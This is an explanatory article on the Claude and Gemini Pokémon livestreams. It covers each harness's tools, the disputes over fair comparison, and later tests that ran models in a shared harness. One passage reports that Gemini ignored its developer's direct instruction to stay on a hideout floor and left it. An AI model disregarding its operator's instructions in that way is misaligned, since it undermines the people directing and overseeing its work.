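# Claude Plays Pokémon and Gemini Plays Pokémon: the dispute over fair comparison

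## What were the two Pokémon streams, and why were they compared?

Claude Plays Pokémon and Gemini Plays Pokémon are Twitch livestreams in which a large language model plays a Game Boy game from the 1990s. A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text, and more recently images, to write text in reply to its input. David Hershey, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, runs the first stream, which opened in February 2025 with Anthropic's model Claude playing Pokémon Red. Joel Zhang, an independent software engineer, started the second a month later with Google's model Gemini playing Pokémon Blue. Gemini finished its game in May 2025, when Claude had not got beyond the third of its game's eight badges. But Hershey and Zhang had written different software around their models, which gave the models different information and tools, so the result was not as clear a win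 for Gemini as it looked.

### The game

Pokémon Red and Blue came out in Japan in 1996 and in the rest of the world two years later. The two games are nearly identical, except that each has a few creatures the other lacks. The player walks a character through towns, caves and open country, catches creatures called Pokémon, and trains them to fight in turn-based battles. Eight towns have a gym, and beating its leader earns a badge. A player with all eight badges can take on the Elite Four and the Champion in five hard battles in a row. Winning these puts the player's team in the Hall of Fame, which counts as finishing the game.

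Much of the game's difficulty comes between battles. Mt. Moon, an early cave, is a multi-level maze. A criminal gang's hideout has floor tiles that send the character spinning in a fixed direction, the Safari Zone limits the number of steps, and near the end the player has to push boulders into the right places. The player also has to run errands, such as talking to a character named Bill before the story can advance, and find special moves that are needed to get through later areas. Few of these decisions are hard on their own, but there are thousands of them, and an errand forgotten early can block progress many hours later.

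*Collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (2018) reports that a person needs about 26 hours on average to finish Pokémon Red. The paper studies Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 experiment in which viewers steered a single game by typing commands into the Twitch chat. Hershey took part of his inspiration from that experiment.

### Harnesses and actions

A language model takes in text and pictures and returns text, so a developer has to write a program that connects it to the game. This program, called a harness or sometimes scaffolding, takes a screenshot from an emulator (software that imitates the Game Boy), sends it to the model with instructions, and turns the reply into button presses.

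The harness also determines what other help the model gets, such as facts from the game's memory, help with walking, and a way to keep notes. Notes are nearly essential because a model can take in only a limited amount of material at once, and a long game soon exceeds it. Help interpreting the screen matters too. In NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, Julian Togelius of New York University said the first hurdle for a language model in any game is working out "What do these pixels mean?"

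In each turn of this loop, called an action or step, the model reasons about the situation, often for several paragraphs, and issues a command that may contain more than one button press. Both camps counted progress in actions. Julian Bradshaw, who followed the streams closely on the discussion forum LessWrong, estimated in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025) that 10,000 actions took Claude about 40 hours.

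### Claude on Pokémon Red

Hershey's job at Anthropic is to help business customers build agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task by itself. In June 2024 he wanted to build one himself to learn how agents behave, and he chose Pokémon because he expected to enjoy it most. A colleague had already tried connecting Claude to the game.

The side project turned out to measure something that ordinary tests did not. In MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), a podcast from the stream's first days, Hershey explained that most tests of language models consist of a question and a graded answer. Very few show whether a model can take in new information, try something else and make progress over many hours, because ten hours of work is hard to grade. Pokémon is easy to grade because a player either has beaten the next gym leader or has not. Hershey told Engadget, for *Claude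 isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, that he had been looking for a way to watch Claude handle a very long task.

Hershey repeated the experiment with each major new model. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never got out of the house where the game begins. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left the house and wandered around. An updated version got its first Pokémon that October. Hershey considered a public stream at that point but decided there would be too little to watch.

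Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), which accompanied the release, reported that the model had beaten three gym leaders and charted its progress beside that of the earlier models. In a post the next day, which Futurism reproduced, Anthropic said the model beat the first leader within hours of starting and the second days later. Winning the three badges took roughly 35,000 actions. The public stream opened the same week.

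Claude earned its three badges, the figure that others would later try to beat, in a run before the stream began. The public attempts went less well. Bradshaw described the first as little more than a test. In the second, Claude took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, earned two badges, and then walked in circles because it never worked out that it had to talk to Bill. That attempt ended at 35,000 actions, about as many as the earlier run had needed for three badges. The same model played both runs, which is a reason not to read much into a one-badge difference between single runs.

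In the third attempt, Claude got out of the Mt. Moon cave by deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint, because the game sends a defeated player back to a Pokémon Center, a kind of hospital, outside the cave. Claude then wrongly concluded that it had made it through the cave and deleted its notes on the route.

Hershey told The Information in the launch week that he doubted Claude 3.7 Sonnet would finish the game. He expected trouble in the Safari Zone, where every wasted step counts, saying that "optimal pathing is not what we're good at yet". More than a month later, Tom's Guide's *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month* reported that the game was still unbeaten.

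### Gemini on Pokémon Blue

Zhang started his stream on 28 March 2025, using the newly released Gemini 2.5 Pro. On his information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he introduced himself as a 30-year-old software engineer "unaffiliated with Google". He chose Blue because Claude was already playing Red and because Blue was the first Pokémon game he had played. Bradshaw found no sign that Google was paying for the experiment, but people in the stream's chat told him the company had emailed Zhang and might have helped with usage limits or credits.

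Hershey's stream inspired Zhang, who liked the idea but thought the Claude setup had "many shortcomings". He wanted to find out how much of the game Gemini could manage with "the right tools". Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) similarly describes the purpose of his first run as developing, live on stream, a harness capable of playing the whole game. Zhang therefore changed the harness during the run whenever Gemini got stuck.

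The two projects had different aims from the start. Hershey mainly wanted to see what each new model could do that the last one could not, while Zhang kept using Gemini 2.5 Pro and worked on the software around it. But both streams showed a chatbot playing the same game, and viewers could compare their progress charts.

### From a lead to a finish

By the middle of April, Gemini was well ahead. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads the product team for Google's AI Studio, posted about its progress and noted that the next best model had only three badges, "though with a different agent harness". On 19 April, Bradshaw quoted the post in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) and compared Google's chart with Anthropic's. The charts used different scales on both axes, but by his reading Gemini had got nearly twice as far. It had also taken only about 68,000 actions, compared with about 215,000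 for the Claude run then being streamed.

Gemini's total is somewhat too low because the counter on Zhang's stream did not run for roughly the first 48 hours. Nearly half of Claude's total came from a very long stall. Claude had obtained Flash, a move that lights up dark caves, at around 118,000 actions, and it made almost no progress in the 500 hours after that.

The size of Gemini's lead also depends on whether effort is counted in actions or hours. Google's chart showed Gemini at about 485 hours of play. At the speeds that Bradshaw's figures imply, 215,000 actions would have taken Claude between 850 and 1,100 hours. Gemini was ahead on both measures, with a third of Claude's actions and about half its hours.

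On 2 May 2025 Gemini beat the Champion and entered the Hall of Fame. Google says the run took 813 hours, which is nearly 34 days of continuous play and about thirty times what a person needs. Bradshaw counted 816 hours and about 106,500 actions in his notes, *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* (2025). He did not consider it a "clean" win because Gemini had received help, but he still called it a notable accomplishment.

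Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared a clip of the victory. He also joked, as Sportskeeda reported, that the company was getting close to "API", or Artificial Pokémon Intelligence. Google's technical report that summer listed Zhang's stream first among its example uses of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and called it "extremely impressive" that the model could keep pursuing its goals long enough to finish the game.

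Reporters were more guarded. Sportskeeda called the result a significant win over Claude but warned that the two models work differently. In TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master*, Eric Hal Schwartz wrote that Claude's failure to finish did not automatically make Gemini the better model, because the two had used different tools. He added that Zhang had occasionally intervened to improve Gemini's reasoning.

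The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* described the setup in more detail. It listed the support Gemini had received and gave an example of Zhang's interventions, a limit on the use of items that let the player escape from a cave. It concluded that nobody yet knew whether Gemini could finish the game without so much guidance. GamesRadar mocked Gemini for taking over 800 hours to beat a children's game.

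When Anthropic relaunched its stream on 22 May with a new model, Claude Opus 4, Zhang restarted his own "by popular request" so that people could watch both games side by side from the beginning. But he asked them not to treat it as a serious competition.

The runs differed in both model and harness, so the published totals could not show how much each contributed to Gemini's lead. Gemini might have been better at the game than Claude, or it might have been equal or even worse but had a better harness, in which case Zhang deserved most of the credit.

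## What help did each model get from its harness?

Both models got a lot of help, much of it the same kind. In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Bradshaw listed what the two harnesses had in common in April 2025. Each gave its model written advice on how to play, screenshots with extra information drawn over them, facts from the game's memory, a way to save text for planning, and a tool for pressing buttons. Each also helped the model find routes, summarized old messages, and used a second copy of the model to criticize the first. The main difference was that Gemini's harness turned more of the game world into text and saved it for later.

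Neither Hershey nor Zhang had published his full harness, so outsiders could not compare the instructions word for word. The public evidence consists of the developers' descriptions, Google's technical report, and what viewers could see on the streams.

### One turn of play

Claude began each turn with a short prompt about playing Pokémon, its own notes, and the recent conversation, which ended with a screenshot of the game after the last button press. Hershey told MLOps Community that the screenshot came with a few facts from the game's memory, such as the character's location. Viewers of the early stream could see that these facts also included money, badges, items, and each Pokémon's health and moves. Claude reasoned about the situation, then used one of three tools to press buttons, edit its notes, or ask the navigator to walk the character somewhere on the screen. If it pressed a button,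 the harness sent back a new screenshot and the next turn began.

Every 30 actions, Claude wrote a summary of what it had done, which replaced the full record. Hershey said the conversation "accordions" as it grows and then shrinks again. Claude took 16,884 actions in the stream's first three days, enough for more than 500 summaries.

Zhang described a similar loop for Gemini in *Gemini Plays Pokemon*. The harness took a screenshot, laid a grid over it, and added the character's position, the state of the party and details of the map. Gemini then either chose a button itself or handed the problem to a specialized agent, another instance of Gemini with narrower instructions. The harness pressed the button, waited for the game to update, and started again. About every 100 actions, a summary replaced the old messages.

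Gemini's prompt gave it the goal of beating Pokémon Blue, explained how to read the text version of the map, and included some general tips, such as using Surf, the move for crossing water, when a long route had water in the middle. Zhang had also installed a patch that redrew the game in the style of its sequels, so Gemini's game had different graphics from Claude's.

### Maps, notes and critics

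*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compares game-playing harnesses by the information they give the model about the game, their tools, how they handle memory, the feedback they give, and whether the model was fine-tuned (trained further for the task). Fine-tuning does not come into this comparison, because Hershey said Claude had no training on Pokémon and Zhang used Google's publicly released model. The harnesses differed in the other four respects.

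| Part of the harness | Claude on Red | Gemini on Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Screenshot with coordinates and marks for walkable tiles | Screenshot with a grid and more detailed text labels |
| Map | Current screen only, plus whatever Claude wrote down | Minimap of all explored tiles, as text |
| Navigation | Navigator: walks to a chosen tile on the screen | Pathfinder: plans a route across the explored map (from 14 April) |
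| Puzzle helper | None | Boulder-puzzle strategist (from late in the first run) |
| Summaries | Every 30 actions | Every 100 actions, compressed again every 1,000 |
| Notes | Knowledge base that Claude edited freely | Fixed list of goals |
| Critic | Reviewed Claude's notes | Reviewed Gemini's play every 25 actions |

The minimap was probably the most important of these differences. The harness recorded each tile the character explored and its type, such as ground, water, grass or spinner. It also counted visits to each tile and marked doors and ladders that led to other maps. Unexplored tiles stayed hidden. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, the prompt instructed Gemini to explore, and the text map showed where the unexplored parts began. Gemini could also use the visit counts to notice that it was revisiting the same tiles.

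Claude had no such record unless it wrote one itself. Bradshaw thought the text labels and minimap gave Gemini a significant advantage because both models were bad at reading the screen. Hershey also said Claude read the screen poorly, and Google reported that Gemini got so little from the raw image that the harness had to supply the necessary information as text.

Claude had better note-taking tools than Gemini. Its knowledge base was a set of entries that stayed in the prompt when the harness cleared the conversation. Claude could record, for example, that electric attacks work well against water Pokémon, and correct the entry later. After the second attempt on stream, Claude got a new system of short-term and long-term text files, which it could edit and archive. In *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, Bradshaw quotes a friend who thought the new system improved Claude's navigation.

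Gemini could not write notes like these. In June 2025, Zhang's page still listed them, with a question mark, as a possible future feature. Gemini instead kept three ranked goals, along with plans for exploration, preparation, team make-up, and what to do if something went wrong.

Over 3,000 actions, Claude's harness summarized its conversation 100 times and Gemini's did so about 30 times, so Gemini kept a longer history between summaries. Each summary can lose a detail or record a mistake as fact. But Google reported that when Gemini's context (the material it was given) grew well past 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, it tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans.

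Claude's critic mainly looked for errors and gaps in the knowledge base. Gemini's critic, which Zhang called Guidance Gemini, reviewed the last 100 actions, pointed out hallucinations, and suggested what to do next under the heading "Walkthrough". These suggestions came from Gemini's training. Zhang had considered giving it a real walkthrough but decided against it for fairness. The advice could be wrong, and Google named the critic as one cause of Gemini's fixations on impossible goals. False beliefs that got into the goals and summaries could take a very long time to remove.

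### Navigator and pathfinder

Hershey gave Claude the navigator because Claude had trouble judging where its character was relative to its destination. Claude named a tile on the screen, and ordinary code worked out the route and walked the character there. Hershey called this the "only" simplification that "we really make for it", but the harness also gave Claude facts from the game's memory and marked the walkable tiles.

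Gemini's pathfinder was a second instance of Gemini, with no route-finding code. It received the map as text, worked out a route by reasoning alone, and checked that route against the map. According to the stream's chat command, it mentally simulated breadth-first search, a standard method for finding the shortest path. By June, Zhang was letting the pathfinder choose its method.

Breadth-first search labels the character's tile 0. It then labels the open tiles next to it 1, the unlabeled open tiles next to those 2, and so on until it reaches the destination. Each label is the smallest number of moves needed to reach that tile, because the search finishes all the tiles at one distance before starting on the next. To recover the route, the search works back from the destination, moving each time to a neighboring tile whose label is one lower.

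Suppose a room has five columns and five rows, both numbered from 0 to 4. A wall fills column 2 except for a gap at row 0. The character stands at column 0, row 2, and wants to reach column 4, row 2. The search produces these labels:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 (gap) | 5 | 6 |
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | wall | 6 | 7 |
| Row 2 | 0 (start) | 1 | wall | 7 | 8 (goal) |
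| Row 3 | 1 | 2 | wall | 8 | 9 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 3 | wall | 9 | 10 |

The goal is four columns away, but the shortest route takes eight moves: two up, four to the right through the gap, and two down. A player who heads straight for the goal hits the wall after one move.

Now suppose the screen shows only rows 1 to 4. The wall appears to run from top to bottom, and a search of the visible tiles labels the eight on the left and then stops. A navigator that uses only the screen cannot reach the goal, even though the goal is visible. Claude would have to work out for itself that there might be a gap further up. If it moved up one row, the gap would come into view and a second request to the navigator would succeed. In a real cave, the gap may be several screens away, and Claude would have to choose a sensible direction at each stage.

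An explored map solves this problem if the player has been to the gap before. The pathfinder can then find all eight moves at once, whatever is on the screen. If Gemini hasn't seen row 0, the gap isn't on the map either, and Gemini has to explore as Claude does.

Bradshaw wrote that Claude had "(arguably) a better pathfinding tool", because it reliably took the character to any valid tile, while Gemini mostly had to find its own way. A commenter under his post disagreed because Claude's navigator reached only as far as the screen, so Claude still had to understand that it should go around walls. Gemini's pathfinder could send the character halfway across a map, although Zhang did not let it route through unexplored tiles. The commenter guessed that Gemini could cross a familiar maze in one or two turns where Claude might take all day, and added that a player who takes that long forgets why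 it went in.

The commenter had the better argument about the mazes that held both models up. Google reported that the pathfinder regularly worked from more than 100,000 tokens and found routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150. No single request to Claude's navigator could do anything comparable. But code that computes a route does not make the slips that a language model can. The pathfinder's performance also depended on the model behind it, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even simpler paths.

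Gemini also had to remember to call the pathfinder, and it sometimes forgot when its Pokémon were in poor health and its reasoning deteriorated into what Google called "panic". After winning the game in May, Gemini played on and got lost in Mt. Moon, which it had already explored. A follower of the stream suggested that the minimap no longer had any unexplored areas to guide it in the right direction.

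### The boulder-puzzle strategist

Zhang's other specialized agent solved the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, the cave before the Elite Four. The player has to push boulders onto switches to open the way, as in the puzzle game Sokoban. This agent was also an instance of Gemini, with a prompt that explained how boulders move and what a solution should look like. It tried sequences of pushes in its reasoning until it found one that worked.

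These puzzles are harder than finding a route because the boulders move too. On a floor with 100 open tiles, a character can stand in 100 places, and adding one boulder raises the number of possible arrangements to 9,900 (100 × 99). The order of moves also matters, because the player has to get behind a boulder to push it and cannot pull it back out of a corner.

Gemini solved two of the four Victory Road puzzles without the strategist. Zhang added the strategist when progress on the third and fourth was slow, and with its help Gemini solved some of the puzzles on the first attempt. Gemini wrote most of the text of both agents' prompts, but it was Zhang who noticed where Gemini was struggling and decided that it needed a specialist.

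### Changes during the first run

Gemini was also stuck when Zhang gave it the pathfinder on 14 April, 17 days into the run. It was on the third basement floor of the Rocket Hideout, the gang's base with the spinning floor tiles. The correct staircase there looks close, but the player can reach it only by a long detour, like the goal behind the wall in the grid. When Gemini decided its moves a few at a time, it kept heading straight for the staircase. The pathfinder planned the whole route in advance and got it through.

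Gemini had probably overtaken Claude before getting a pathfinder, because the hideout comes after the dark tunnel for which the game provides Flash, the move that Claude had obtained before its long stall. Gemini had the minimap by the time of Bradshaw's comparison, but the public descriptions do not give a date for every feature, so nobody can say exactly which harness produced which part of the lead.

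Zhang also made smaller changes, such as editing the prompt to discourage Gemini from planning routes between floors, which he had noticed led to hallucinations. He maintained that his changes improved Gemini's general reasoning and, with one exception, were never hints about particular places. The exception was telling Gemini to talk to a member of the gang twice to get the Lift Key, which operates the hideout's elevator. Zhang considered having to talk twice a bug in the game, and the later Pokémon Yellow fixed it.

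Bradshaw reported another intervention that is hard to reconcile with that account. While Gemini was stuck in the hideout, Zhang told it directly to stay on the third basement floor and solve the maze. This told Gemini which floor the route was on, but not the route itself. The intervention failed because Gemini refused the instruction and left the floor.

When viewers asked whether all this was cheating, Zhang replied that Claude's harness had gone through similar refinements before its stream began. That is true but incomplete. Hershey had tried several designs, though he said he had removed a lot of complexity over time. Claude's new memory files show that work on the harness continued after the launch.

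But Claude got those files between attempts and had to start the next attempt from the beginning. Gemini kept its badges and its place in the game each time Zhang improved the harness. Its 813 hours include more than two weeks without the pathfinder and most of the game without the strategist, so they do not measure how long Gemini would need to finish Pokémon Blue with any one version of the harness.

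### Rules for the second run

Zhang designed the second run to remove this problem. He started it on 17 May, made minor improvements to the harness, and restarted it alongside Claude five days later. Gemini began with an empty memory, and Zhang promised not to change the prompts or tools while it played. He would step in only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, and he warned that he might take weeks to decide that this had happened. He would then repair the harness and start the run again from the beginning, rather than let it continue as he had in the first run.

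Zhang added an instruction telling Gemini to act like someone who had never played the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. In the first run, Gemini had spent many hours looking for tea for a thirsty guard. The guard wants tea in the 2004 remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, but in the original games he wants a drink from a vending machine, and there is no tea. Google reported that the new instruction seemed to prevent several such mistakes, though it may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge at a few important points.

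Gemini finished the second run under these rules, which showed that the completed harness could get it through the whole game without further repairs. But the run did not isolate the effect of Zhang's improvements, because the first run used the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the second used the May version.

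## What did Hershey, Zhang and observers regard as a fair comparison?

In April 2025, a viral post on X claimed that Gemini had surpassed Claude at Pokémon. TechCrunch's *Debates over AI benchmarking have reached Pokémon* reported that Gemini had reached Lavender Town, while Claude had been stuck in Mt. Moon. Hershey and Zhang made more modest claims for their streams than many of their viewers did. The viewers argued about whether Gemini had cheated and how much help a model should get before its success no longer counts as its own.

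### Two results out of four

To find out whether the model or the harness made the difference, a tester would need four results, one for each model in each harness. The streams supplied two of them. When Gemini finished in May 2025, the badge counts were:

| Observed | Hershey's harness | Zhang's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | ? |
| Gemini | ? | 8 |

Going from one known result to the other changes the model and the harness at the same time, so the five-badge gap fits almost any numbers in the empty cells. The next two tables fill them with invented numbers. In one, the model makes all the difference:

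| Invented: the model decides | Hershey's harness | Zhang's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini | 8 | 8 |

In the other, the harness does:

| Invented: the harness decides | Hershey's harness | Zhang's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8 |
| Gemini | 3 | 8 |

A viewer of the two streams would have seen exactly the same thing in both cases.

The effects of the model and the harness might also depend on each other. Zhang built his harness around the places where Gemini failed, so it might suit Gemini well and do little for Claude. Suppose both empty cells held a 4. If we started with Claude in Hershey's harness, changing only the model or only the harness would gain one badge, but changing both would gain five. Most of the gap would then come from the match between Gemini and Zhang's harness, so it couldn't be meaningfully divided between the model and the harness.

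Karten and colleagues make the same complaint about the 2025 Pokémon demonstrations in general. They add that developers used different games and measures of success, and that some harnesses had built-in assumptions that made the screen easier to interpret.

### Luck

Each known result also comes from very few runs, and many accidents can happen in a long game. In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Bradshaw called this "model RNG", after the random number generators that decide chance events in games. Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its inventory happened to be full and it could not accept an item it needed. Claude's time in Mt. Moon varied enormously between attempts, depending on where it wandered.

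Completion times also vary between runs under controlled conditions. When Karten and colleagues later ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 several times in the same harness, it took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes to beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald.

Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs. He thought this might take a year, by which time there would be new models to test. Repeating runs helps because good and bad luck partly cancel out in an average. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run.

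Gemini's first completed run took 813 hours. At that pace, ten consecutive runs would take 339 days, and ten runs for each of the four combinations would take 3.7 years. A tester could run the games in parallel but would still have to pay for all of them.

Luck was probably the smaller problem in May 2025. Claude had made several attempts without getting past three badges, and bad luck is a poor explanation for a five-badge gap. Luck matters more when both models finish and one takes somewhat longer. Ten more runs of Claude in Hershey's harness and ten more of Gemini in Zhang's would have given more precise results, but would not have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the harness.

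### Hershey's aims

Hershey told Engadget that he used Pokémon to get to know a new model and find out what he could learn from it. He described the stream to The Information as a "more visceral way of seeing general improvement on intelligence" than ordinary tests.

Hershey did not need the strongest possible harness for that purpose. Bradshaw quotes him saying he explicitly tried not to "hyper engineer" it to give Claude the best chance of winning. Hershey thought it would be "trivial" to build a better Pokémon-beating program with Claude as one part. Bradshaw was not sure it would be trivial, but he noted that a small neural network that learned the game by trial and error had already beaten Pokémon Red that February.

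In the Engadget interview, Hershey said that ideally a model would start a game with "no preparation, no guidance" and learn everything itself. He aimed to get as close to that as he could. He could have programmed a route for Claude to follow, but that would only have tested whether Claude follows instructions, which he already knew it does. Roughly speaking, he was willing to help Claude see the game by giving it facts from the game's memory, but reluctant to tell it what to do.

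Comparing successive Claude models works if the harness stays the same, however good or bad it is. Hershey's harness changed somewhat, so his series has a milder form of the problem in the tables above.

In April 2025, before Gemini had finished the game, he also doubted how long the test would be useful. He thought a slightly better Claude might learn a "tiny set of skills" and finish the game, leaving nothing interesting to measure.

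By January 2026 he sounded more positive. He told the Wall Street Journal that Pokémon was a great way to evaluate a model "in a quantitative way", according to iPhone in Canada's *Why Your Childhood Pokémon Games Are the Newest Test for Advanced AI*. He also said the game was much less constrained than Pong and other games researchers had used before. This is consistent with his earlier doubt, which was about what would happen once Claude won. Claude Opus 4.5 was still trying to finish the game at the time, according to a summary of the Journal's article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Anthropic updates Claude’s founding document*.

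Hershey told the Journal that much of the progress came from better harnesses, including memory systems that help a model remember details from earlier in the game. He was talking about Pokémon-playing models in general and does not appear to have commented publicly on Gemini's run.

### Zhang's aims

Zhang was constantly asked about the comparison and gave a consistent answer. On his information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, he asked people not to treat the stream as a benchmark. "You can't really make direct comparisons", he wrote, because the models had different tools and received different information. He suggested that viewers watch both and decide which they preferred.

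When a Reddit user asked in April why Gemini had been so much more successful than Claude, Zhang, who had written Gemini's framework, replied, "Better framework, in my opinion." He knew how much Gemini had struggled without particular tools, but he had no result for Claude with the same tools. His plans in June 2025 included runs with a different model, "e.g. Claude or o3" (o3 was an OpenAI model). A run with Claude would have supplied one of the two missing combinations of model and framework.

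Some viewers thought the minimap was cheating. Zhang called this a subjective question but disagreed. He argued that people build a mental map as they play, and that the minimap made up for language models not yet being able to do this by themselves.

This is a reasonable defense of giving a model some kind of map, but a weaker defense of the map Gemini had, which came from the game's memory and recorded every explored tile correctly. A person's mental map has gaps and mistakes, and depends on having looked at the screen properly. The minimap therefore reduced how much Gemini had to read from the screen as well as how much it had to remember. That may be acceptable in a test of whether a model can pursue a goal for weeks, but not in a test of whether it can keep track of where it has been.

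Hershey had accepted the same principle when he helped Claude read the screen. He and Zhang differed over how far to take it.

### How much help is too much?

Bradshaw took a stricter view than either developer. He wrote that for Pokémon to be a good benchmark, language models should manage it "mostly on their own without specialized tools". If they get too much help, the test measures the harness far more than the model.

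A commenter under his post pointed out that programs had been beating Pokémon for years, and linked to PokeBotBad, a bot with no language model that finished in 1 hour 48 minutes in 2017. Bradshaw considered it a programmed bot and not an AI in the relevant sense, but he and the commenter agreed that the streams were interesting because nobody had trained these models to play. A developer could keep moving decisions out of the model and into ordinary code until only a program like PokeBotBad was left, and there would be no obvious point at which the victory stopped being the model's.

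Bradshaw's standard, "mostly on their own", has no clear boundary. He acknowledged the need for a balance, since models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could barely get out of the first room without a refined harness. A test also can't rank models if they all score close to zero.

Another commenter proposed letting the model write its own harness. It would get the game files, an emulator and programming tools, and would have to find and work around its own weaknesses. A good harness would count in the model's favor, whereas the streams partly tested "one coder's ability to make agent harnesses". Bradshaw replied that Gemini had so far only written what a developer told it to, and he doubted that the models of the time understood their own flaws well enough to do more. The commenter thought the test was worth setting up anyway, to see when models would start to succeed.

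The commenter who raised the charge of gatekeeping thought Bradshaw was attacking a straw man, since nobody had called the streams a rigorous test and they were obviously for fun. Gemini had got a long way with a fairly light harness, and the commenter saw no reason not to call that a win. To this commenter, it seemed "gatekeep-y" to expect people to use something like Claude's harness, which was not public and was not getting Claude through the game.

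The commenter was right that Claude's harness should not automatically be the standard. It came first, but that did not make it neutral, and outsiders could not use the full version, although Hershey had published a stripped-down one. But Bradshaw had asked readers to pay attention to how each test was run before judging the models by it, not to adopt Claude's harness. Running both models on Zhang's harness, or on one written by a third person, would have met his objection equally well. As for the straw man, Kilpatrick's post did mention the different harness, but readers can easily forget that caveat when they are told that one model has surpassed another.

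After Gemini finished, the argument on LessWrong turned to the tools Zhang had added during the run. One person called adding them "kind of cheating". Another replied that it was not cheating in any practical sense, because companies that deploy AI have developers who notice where it fails and add special handling. By that reasoning, a heavily supported run would realistically show how people use these models.

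Hershey's day job gives this some support, since he applied what he learned from the Pokémon project directly to customers' systems, according to *Anthropic updates Claude’s founding document*. But a company usually wants its fixes to work on the next job, whereas Zhang's fixes helped Gemini get through the game it was already playing. Zhang's second run was a better test in this respect because the tools were in place from the start, though they had still been built around the same game.

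The person who made the practical argument also thought it was a reason to doubt that such models were becoming generally capable of acting independently. If developers remove one narrow obstacle at a time, they reasoned, the resulting ability may not carry over to other goals. Someone else called this a bizarre extrapolation, since people have such general abilities and future AI systems could too. That objection doesn't refute the weaker point that a boulder-puzzle specialist's success is little evidence about anything other than boulder puzzles.

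A test with a minimal harness could instead understate what a model can do. In a later LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggested that leaving out a good harness may be like testing a model "without parts of their brain active". The comparison fits notes best, because a test without them would mostly show that a model can't remember what the harness has deleted. Even Hershey, who wanted to give as little guidance as possible, let Claude keep notes.

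It works less well for tools that do part of the job. The pathfinder's routes were at least evidence of what Gemini could do when prompted properly. Claude's harness was less ambitious, but its navigator's routes were evidence only that Claude could pick a destination.

### Three questions

Some of these people were disagreeing about the facts, but many were answering different questions.

One question is which model is better under equal conditions. To answer it, a tester has to run both models in the same harness, from the same point in the same game, and repeat the runs. Bradshaw was right to object to claims about Gemini that relied on the streams to answer this question. Even a shared harness could favor Gemini if Zhang had tuned it on Gemini's mistakes. Testing the models in several harnesses would show whether the ranking changes. The tester also has to decide which model runs the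 pathfinder and critic. If Claude played but these were still copies of Gemini, the result would reflect both models.

People who defend engineered support usually want to know what each model can do with the best support available. In a test of that, the harnesses should differ, because each developer should be free to build whatever suits the model. Developers should have equal time and money, and the same rules about what is off limits, such as a walkthrough or a programmed route. Gemini's second run came fairly close to this kind of test, but Claude's stream did not, because Hershey had deliberately limited Claude's support. Gemini's victory therefore showed what Gemini could do with strong support, but nobody had found out what Claude could do with the same amount.

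Bradshaw's own standard and Hershey's ideal of no guidance both concern what a model can do nearly alone. Neither stream tested this in the spring of 2025, because both harnesses gave too much help. A test with little beyond screenshots, buttons and notes would come closer. A success on that test could be credited almost entirely to the model, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because it might only mean that the model could not read the screen.

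## What did tests with a shared harness, and runs with less help, show?

From spring 2025, several people ran different models in the same harness, which the two streams had not done. Complete games are expensive, so most of these tests stopped at the first or third gym. Meanwhile, the streams continued with newer models and, in Gemini's case, with much less help.

### Different Gemini models in Zhang's harness

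Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, compares several Gemini models in Zhang's harness, all starting with Charmander. Google measured their progress in hours because Gemini 2.5 Flash acted faster than 2.5 Pro but needed more actions. Changing the model strongly affected progress, so the harness was not enough to get just any model through the game. But Zhang had built the harness around 2.5 Pro's mistakes, which may have favored that model.

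Zhang also tried an informal ablation, a test that removes one component to see how much performance depends on it. For one part of the game, he gave Gemini only the text, without screenshots, and it played roughly as well as before. Although the test covered only that part, it suggests that better vision was not the main reason for Gemini's progress.

Gemini's second run, with the finished harness, took 406.5 hours. That was almost exactly half as long as the first run, even though Gemini also went through the Seafoam Islands, a difficult cave it had skipped the first time. It got through the Safari Zone in 5 attempts, compared with 17 in the first run. Some of the improvement may have come from the newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and some from luck.

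### Claude and Gemini in the same harness

In April 2025, an anonymous experimenter ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red in the same harness, a comparison that viewers of the streams had been arguing about. *Research Notes*, posted on LessWrong, describes the test. The experimenter started with the simplified code that Hershey had published and added coordinates, colored marks for walkable and blocked tiles, map labels that the model could write, a record of visited tiles, and a critic.

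Even with this help, all three models usually headed for the bed or the plant in the first room, mistaking it for the staircase. They often needed 50 to 70 actions to find the real one. Claude was the worst at recognizing what was on the screen but the most likely to notice that its earlier claims were nonsense. o3 played some of the best openings, but it held on to its mistakes. It once spent 800 actions, costing about $100, on something it had mistaken for a Pokémon Center.

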